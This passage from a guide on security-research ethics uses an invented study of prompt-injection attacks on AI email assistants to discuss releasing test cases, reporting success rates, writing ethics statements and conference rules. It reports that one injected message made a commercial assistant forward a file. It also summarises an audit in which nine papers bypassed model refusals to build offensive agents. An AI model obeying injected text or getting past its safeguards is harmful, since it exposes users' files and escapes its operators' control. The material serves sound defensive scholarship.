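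| Borrowed, non-commercial | 30 | Full copies, in a separate folder | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Borrowed, no redistribution | 20 | Rebuild script and checksums | The source's own terms |
| The team's own, awaiting a fix | 15 | Checksums and results only | Full copies after the fix |

Readers can download 165 cases (82.5%) immediately and rebuild another 20 as long as the sources remain available. The team also releases the invented mailbox, the assistant's code, the scoring program, the settings and the model versions. It checks the code for examples copied from the 35 cases that readers can't download, since a programmer may have used one to test the scoring.

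The team handles each log according to the case it came from. It can publish all 2,475 logs of the 165 copied cases after removing account details and keys. It removes the owner's text from the 300 logs of the restricted cases and withholds all 225 logs of the unfixed cases.

Checksums also let the team prove later that it did not replace a withheld case with a more convincing one. The team should add a long random string to each of the 15 files before calculating its checksum. Otherwise, someone who knows the team's usual invoice could discover a withheld instruction by trying likely ones until one produces the published checksum. The team should release the random strings along with the cases.

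The public files go in one Zenodo record, and the 15 cases with their logs go in another with restricted access. The 20 borrowed cases can't go in the restricted record either, because their owner has not agreed to let the team choose who receives copies.

### Reporting the success rate

Suppose the owner of the restricted texts allowed the team to run them on all three models, and the full experiment gave these results.

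| Cases | Number | Successful runs | All runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied in full | 165 | 675 | 2,475 | 27.3% |
| Rebuilt by script | 20 | 150 | 300 | 50.0% |
| Withheld until a fix | 15 | 135 | 225 | 60.0% |
| All | 200 | 960 | 3,000 | 32.0% |

Somebody who repeats only the 165 public cases will probably get a success rate of about 27%, compared with 32.0% for the full set. Chance does not explain this gap of 4.7 percentage points. On the assumptions used earlier to plan the study's size, two sets of five runs on the same 165 cases would typically differ by about 1.5 points for one model. The gap exists because the team withheld cases that worked well, so the public set understates the assistant's weakness.

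The invented paper could put it this way:

> Attacks succeeded in 960 of 3,000 runs (32.0%). On the 165 cases that readers can download, they succeeded in 27.3% of runs. Adding the 20 cases that readers can rebuild raises the rate to 29.7%. Attacks succeeded in 60.0% of runs on the remaining 15 cases, which we are withholding until a company fixes a flaw we have reported.

The appendix should also list every model's result on every case, including the withheld cases, and identify each case by a number that does not hint at the product or the flaw. If four of the 20 sources later disappear, a reader can then add up the original results for the remaining 181 cases and compare them with new results on the same cases.

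Once the company's fix passes the retest, the team publishes the 15 cases and their logs. Readers can then download 180 cases, on which the original rate was 30.0%. The fix may never come, so the appendix should also name a date, such as the symposium's opening on August 11, 2027, when the team will decide again and publish its reasons. The team can release the cases if the company has abandoned the product by then, because withholding them would protect few people. If thousands of customers still use the product and the company is still working on a fix, the team should withhold the cases and set another date.

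## Writing and judging the ethics statement

Readers can recalculate the invented team's success rates from its artifacts, but the files don't show whether the email company agreed to the tests or whether the doctoral student felt free to refuse to run them. Authors explain such things in an ethics statement, a short section or appendix about whom the study could harm, what the authors did about it and why they went ahead.

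A good ethics statement makes claims that a reader can check, rather than vague ones such as "we behaved responsibly". For example, if the team writes that it sent 14 messages between two mailboxes it owns (the ten it planned, plus four repeats of the one that worked), a reviewer can ask for the log and count them.

### The USENIX analysis, step by step

In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX asks authors to provide a stakeholder analysis, or to use a different method and justify it. Authors start a stakeholder analysis by listing everyone the study might affect, including companies, society at large and the researchers themselves. Davis and colleagues' table of typical stakeholders is useful for making this list. It includes adversaries, whom a team may leave out because it doesn't want to help them.

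The authors then describe the impact on each party twice, once for the research and once for its publication. The invented team's notes might look like this:

| Party | Harm from the research | Harm from publication | What the team did | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email company | Staff investigate the test messages | Criminals copy the attack | Sent 14 messages by hand, reported the flaw | Lost staff time |
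| The company's customers | A test message reaches a stranger | Thieves take their files | Used only its own mailboxes, withheld 15 cases | Attackers may reconstruct the attack |
| Model providers | Attack text sets off alarms | Attackers learn which models are weak | Limited the rate of calls, reported the results | A few false alarms |
| Owners of borrowed cases | Restricted text reaches a provider | Copies spread | Asked permission, released a script instead of 20 cases | Readers may ignore the licences |
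| Doctoral student | A closed account | A legal threat | Used the senior researcher's account | A threat could still name the student |

Ethical principles, such as the four in *The Menlo Report*, come next. They matter because some wrongs cause no visible damage. USENIX distinguishes tangible harms, such as lost money or exposure to disturbing material, from violations of people's rights. If the team had copied a stranger's letter into its mailbox and she never found out, the team would still have violated her privacy, even though she lost nothing measurable.

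Authors also have to list the harms they reduced and those they did not. They will be most tempted to leave the last column of the table empty, but an empty column is hard to believe in a study that attacks a commercial product.

Finally, the authors explain why they decided to do the research and to publish it. They can weigh harms against benefits, ask whether the study violates anyone's rights, or do both. If both approaches support the same conclusion, USENIX wants to see both, since that gives more confidence in it. If they disagree, the authors should explain which they followed and why.

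If the company never answered the invented team's letter, weighing harms and benefits would favour testing the product, because the fourteen messages might take up two days of an engineer's time while the result could protect every customer. But the company did not consent, and the team had accepted terms that forbid bypassing safeguards. A team that went ahead would have to say in its ethics statement that it gave more weight to the customers' safety than to its promise. It should also state its assumptions, such as the two days, so that a reader who thinks two weeks more likely can redo the weighing.

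The decision to publish needs its own reasons because by then the engineer's time has already been used, and the main question is whether the paper will help criminals before the company fixes the flaw. USENIX reminds authors that the right decision is sometimes not to publish finished research.

USENIX also warns authors against making a decision first and then looking for an argument to support it. It suggests asking how an outsider would judge the study. This is much easier before the first run, when the team can still change its plan without losing a year's work.

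### Why approval and precedent are not enough

Many authors would rather cite approval from a university ethics board than write an ethics analysis. USENIX does not accept board approval as a substitute, because it does not expect boards to understand security research or the customs of the field. The ACM CCS 2026 *Call for Papers* describes board approval as "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient".

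Interviews in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) support this position. The researchers interviewed said that most ethics boards lack the expertise to advise on technical studies and usually don't review them in detail. A board also depends on what researchers tell it, and one interviewee had seen authors give as little information as possible to get an easy approval. Some researchers have no board to ask, and USENIX wants them to say so if they study people.

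The invented team's board would probably decide that a study of invented mail needs no review. That would be a reasonable judgment about whether the study involves human subjects, but readers would learn nothing from it about the company's engineers or the owners of the borrowed cases.

Precedent has a different weakness. An earlier paper may have used the same method when it was worth the risk, but its results are now public, so repeating the experiment may bring less benefit for the same harm. If a paper has already shown that this company's assistant leaks files, a second team would take up the engineer's time and learn very little. Earlier papers are still worth reading for the parties and precautions they list.

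### What the conferences require

The four leading security conferences had noticeably different rules for 2026.

| Conference | Papers that need a statement | Main content | What can happen if a paper falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX | All | Stakeholder analysis, or a justified alternative | Rejection, possibly without review |
| IEEE S&P | All, though the text may be "None" | Steps taken over flaws, human subjects and sensitive data | Rejection, on the advice of an ethics committee |
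| ACM CCS | Those with potential ethical concerns | Risks, benefits and steps to reduce harm | Rejection without review if a required appendix is missing |
| NDSS | None | Ethical risks and steps to reduce them, if the authors see any | Rejection if the authors did not adequately address ethical concerns |

NDSS is less lenient than it looks in the table. The ethics section is optional, but authors must still anticipate and address the harms of both conducting and publishing their research. IEEE S&P also requires authors to report flaws to the affected companies by the end of the rebuttal period, when authors answer reviewers' questions, unless the chairs allow longer.

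For 2027, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional but strongly encourages it. Reviewers will still evaluate the ethics of every submission and may ask authors for more information, and the conference may reject papers on ethical grounds. USENIX expects that most papers will use established methods and need only "limited ethical analysis". However, it still directs authors to the 2026 guidelines, which reject appeals to precedent. An established method can therefore shorten the analysis, but authors still have to check that nothing important has changed. The invented team could cover its self-built assistant in a few sentences and devote most of the statement to the commercial product.

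For 2027, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires every author to fill in an ethics field when registering a paper, and accepted papers must include an ethics section in their final version. Authors may write "None", but the organisers expect this to be rare and encourage them to explain how they reached that conclusion. NDSS kept its ethics section optional.

At IEEE S&P and NDSS, an ethics committee looks only at papers that reviewers flag. Reviewers who know the technical field well may see no ethical problem in a study of software, in which case no ethics specialist will read the statement.

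### Should every paper need a statement?

The best evidence on compulsory statements comes from Hantke and colleagues. They analysed 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms from the four conferences, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers between April 2025 and January 2026.

USENIX first required an ethics statement from every author in 2025, and many authors did not notice. The conference rejected more than 20% of the papers in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked the section. Rejection is a severe penalty for a missing page, and the high rate is probably due more to authors not reading the rules closely than to how they had treated anyone.

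Supporters of a required ethics section argue that if it were voluntary, the papers that need it most would leave it out. One interviewee said the papers with the most ethical problems come from researchers who don't realise that ethics applies to their work. The University of Minnesota researchers who sent flawed code to Linux developers, for example, thought they were studying a process and not people. More than half of the interviewees said writing the section helped them reflect on their research. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX 2025 than for any other conference.

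Opponents of mandatory ethics sections argue that authors write them poorly when forced to. Two junior interviewees admitted to copying phrases from other papers or using a language model to write the section. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complex password rules, which led people to reuse weak passwords. Others doubted that a cryptographic proof needs an ethics section, or thought it unfair to burden everybody because of a few bad papers. One committee chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it".

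Hantke and colleagues favour compulsory ethics sections with clear exceptions. Authors would answer four short questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed, and could then certify that their paper needs no further discussion.

None of this evidence shows that compulsory statements changed how researchers behave. The interviewees agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most, and they may have wanted to give respectable answers. Nobody compared studies from before and after the rule. Still, a short compulsory form seems better than an optional appendix, because authors who see no problem are the most likely to skip an optional one. The IEEE symposium's 2027 field is close to such a form. A cryptographer can fill it in with two sentences, which reviewers can then question.

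### What published papers report

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined how papers discussed ethics before ethics statements were mandatory. They recorded whether each of the 1,154 papers from the four conferences in 2024 discussed ethics, a review board, disclosure of flaws or any of the Menlo principles. Two or three people coded each of the first 460 papers. One person coded each remaining paper, and the lead researcher checked a tenth of the total.

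They found no discussion of ethics in 839 papers (73%). Of the rest, 270 had a dedicated ethics section and 45 discussed ethics elsewhere in the text. Most of the 839 presented theory, proofs, system designs or methods for detecting flaws, and no conference required a discussion of ethics that year, so not all of these omissions were failures.

The gap between fields is more worrying. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 (about 21%) of the other 1,038. Researchers who run user studies have checklists and review boards to prompt them to consider ethics, while teams that attack software often have neither, even if the software handles other people's mail.

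The discussions also varied in quality. Some authors explained a decision at each stage of the study. A few wrote only that they had followed ethical guidelines, without naming any. Just 159 papers (14%) discussed balancing or reducing risks.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues found more careful thinking in their 24 interviews than in the papers. Several interviewees had dropped ideas because they could find no ethical way to test them, and such decisions never appear in print. Some interviewees would reject unethical work outright, while others would publish it as a lesson.

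Reviewers can also misjudge a study if the authors leave out local facts. One interviewee recalled an American reviewer who objected to a study because they wrongly assumed that students at that university shared rooms. A sentence about the housing might have prevented the objection.

### An audit of 54 papers on AI attackers

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) is a narrower audit of papers that present autonomous offensive agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a break-in. This research has more obvious potential for misuse because someone who obtains such a program can use it against a stranger's network.

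They found 35 papers among 215 search results from Scopus, an index of academic literature. They found another 19, mostly preprints, among papers that cite either of two early works in the field, one of which was their own, from 2023. They excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only generate attack code.

Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven points drawn from the Menlo principles and the conferences' 2026 rules. For most points, they recorded whether the authors had addressed the point explicitly, partly or not at all. Happe coded the papers, two language models coded them again as a check, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

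| What the authors reported | Papers | Share of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections for the experiment, such as an isolated machine | 49 | 91% |
| That others could misuse the program | 31 | 57% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards, without reporting this to the provider | 9 | 17% |
| Weighing harms against benefits and stating a decision | 4 | 7% |

Nearly all the authors described how they protected their own laboratory, but few described any protection for people a criminal might attack with the program. Happe and Cito call this a gap of roughly four to one between recognising misuse and acting on it.

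The size of that gap depends on what counts as a concrete measure. The count included reporting a flaw or a bypass, restricting access to the program for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to language models. It excluded general advice, such as keeping systems up to date, although such advice can work well against the well-known attacks that most of the programs used. Including general advice raises the share to about a third of the papers and narrows the gap to about two to one. But 15 of the 31 papers that recognised misuse still offered no measure of any kind.

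The safeguard bypasses are easier to judge. In all nine papers the authors got around a model's refusals, and none mentioned telling the company that made the model. Happe and Cito acknowledge that the practice goes back to both early papers, including their own. If the trick was already widely known, a report might have added little, but an email would have taken almost no effort.

Nine papers might also have needed an ethics review but did not mention one. In four of these, the program reached a purpose-built test system over the public internet. That system was a legitimate target, but a mistake could have sent the program to someone else's system.

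An audit of ethics statements can't establish what the researchers did. Some may have warned a provider without mentioning it, or withheld their code for safety without giving the reason. Others may have described a machine as isolated when it was not properly isolated. Happe and Cito are careful to treat a missing item as a gap in reporting, not as grounds for accusation.

Most of the 54 papers also predate the 2026 rules, so omitting a section did not break those rules. The figures are a baseline for later comparison. Happe and Cito expect the gap to persist because authors can meet most of the requirements by describing harms without preventing any. That seems likely at conferences with vague rules, but less so under the 2026 USENIX guidelines, which required authors to list their mitigations and the harms that remained.

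### Questions to ask about common sentences

Reviewers can ask for evidence that research was ethical, and some of that evidence is hard to invent. One reviewer was therefore a little too pessimistic in telling Sri Ramulu and colleagues that reviewers can determine only whether authors addressed the ethical issues in writing, not whether the research was ethical.

| Sentence in a statement | Follow-up question | Evidence that would help |
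|---|---|---|
| "We used only public data" | Would the people in the data expect this use? | The source, its terms and what the authors removed |
| "No real systems were harmed" | Which outside systems received traffic, and how would the authors have noticed harm? | A list of services, request counts and network logs |
| "All licences were respected" | Which licence covers each item, and who granted it? | An inventory, the licence files and any letters from owners |
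| "Our ethics board exempted the study" | What did the board know about the attacks? | The application and the reply, with names removed |
| "We followed responsible disclosure" | Whom did the authors tell, when, and what happened? | Dates, recipients and the result of any retest |
| "We ran the attacks in isolation" | What protects other people after the release? | The release terms and advice for defenders |

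The statement "We used only public data" describes how the authors got the data but doesn't justify using it, since leaked mail is public too. If the authors used shared chatbot conversations, a reviewer could ask whether those users agreed to this kind of research, and what the authors did about other people mentioned in the chats. A good answer might be that they used only counts and quoted nobody. If the authors invented a mailbox, they can make a stronger statement instead: "We wrote every message ourselves or generated it without basing it on real mail."

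"No real systems were harmed" can mean that a study used no outside systems, or that it used several and received no complaints. Zhang, Xie and colleagues wrote that their attacks on phone agents involved no production systems, although three of the five agents relied on OpenAI's models. A reviewer would have found this by asking for a list of outside services. Authors who use outside systems should explain how they looked for harm. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that no harm occurred if the operators did not know about the test.

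"All licences were respected" is the easiest of these claims to test, because the files are usually public. Suppose ten of the 100 borrowed cases that the invented team releases have the wrong licence. A reviewer who traces five random cases to their original sources has a 42% chance of finding at least one error, and tracing ten raises the chance to 67%. The reviewer should also search the logs for text from the 20 restricted cases.

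At conferences with anonymous review, authors must remove their own and their university's names from letters submitted as evidence. A letter from the email company may also reveal an unfixed flaw, so authors can describe it in the statement and offer a redacted copy.

Reviewers should ask about a vague sentence in an ethics statement but not treat it as proof of misconduct. A fluent statement is weak evidence of good conduct, particularly now that a language model can write one in seconds. Reviewers should look for details they can compare with the rest of the paper or its logs, such as the number of runs, and check one or two of them.

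### A statement for the invented study

The invented team submits its paper to USENIX in January 2027, so it does not have to include a statement. It should include one anyway, because reviewers will judge its ethics and will certainly ask about the commercial product. Here is a first draft, for the case in which the company never answered the team's request:

> We attacked an email assistant that we built and filled with invented mail. We replaced its "send" function with a stand-in, so no message left our machines. Two of the three models run on the servers of commercial providers whose terms allow these tests, and we made at most 30 calls a minute. We also sent 14 messages by hand to a commercial assistant, between two mailboxes that we own. The company had not answered our request for permission, and its terms forbid bypassing safeguards. We went ahead because our own assistant lacks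 the company's filters, so we could not use it to test them. Staff at the company may have lost time investigating our messages. One message made the commercial assistant forward a file. We told the company and both model providers on January 26, 2027, the day we confirmed the leak. We are withholding 15 test cases that could help somebody repeat the attack. Of the 120 test cases we borrowed, we are releasing 100 under their original licences. The owner of the other 20 allowed us to run them on all three models but not to share them. Our ethics board decided that the study did not need review. We are publishing because customers can protect themselves by switching off automatic sending.

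The draft is better than most of the statements Happe and Cito describe. The team admits that it broke the terms, gives a reason specific to this test, and names a harm to the company. A reviewer can check the 14 messages against the product log and the 100 cases against the licence files.

It also contains a false sentence. The stand-in kept email from leaving the machines, but every run on a commercial model sent the test messages to a provider. The team probably meant that no email was sent, but a reviewer who noticed the mistake might doubt the rest of the statement.

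The team does not mention the doctoral student, although USENIX asks in its 2026 guidelines how the team protected its members and whether the most junior could decide for themselves. The team argues from benefits alone and never mentions the company's right to refuse. It also does not say whether the board saw the plan for the product test, and without that the board's decision means little. Nor does it discuss the harm that remains after it withholds the 15 cases. Happe and Cito recommend considering how better models could change the risks, which matters here because a future model might reconstruct the attack from the paper.

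The team could correct the second sentence and add this paragraph:

> The product test used the senior researcher's account, and the student on our team could decline to take part without any effect on their thesis. The company had a right to refuse the test, and we would have cancelled it if they had. Our ethics board saw the full plan, including this test. Withholding the 15 cases may only delay an attacker, and better models may shorten the delay. If the company has not fixed the leak by August 11, 2027, we will review whether to keep withholding the cases.

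With these changes, a reader knows what the team did, what it left unsolved and which decision is open to dispute. One reviewer may accept the product test because it was small and exposed a danger to customers. Another may argue that silence does not count as permission and recommend rejection. If the committee agrees with the second reviewer, removing the product result from the paper would not undo the test, but the team could offer to publish the committee's objection alongside its own account.
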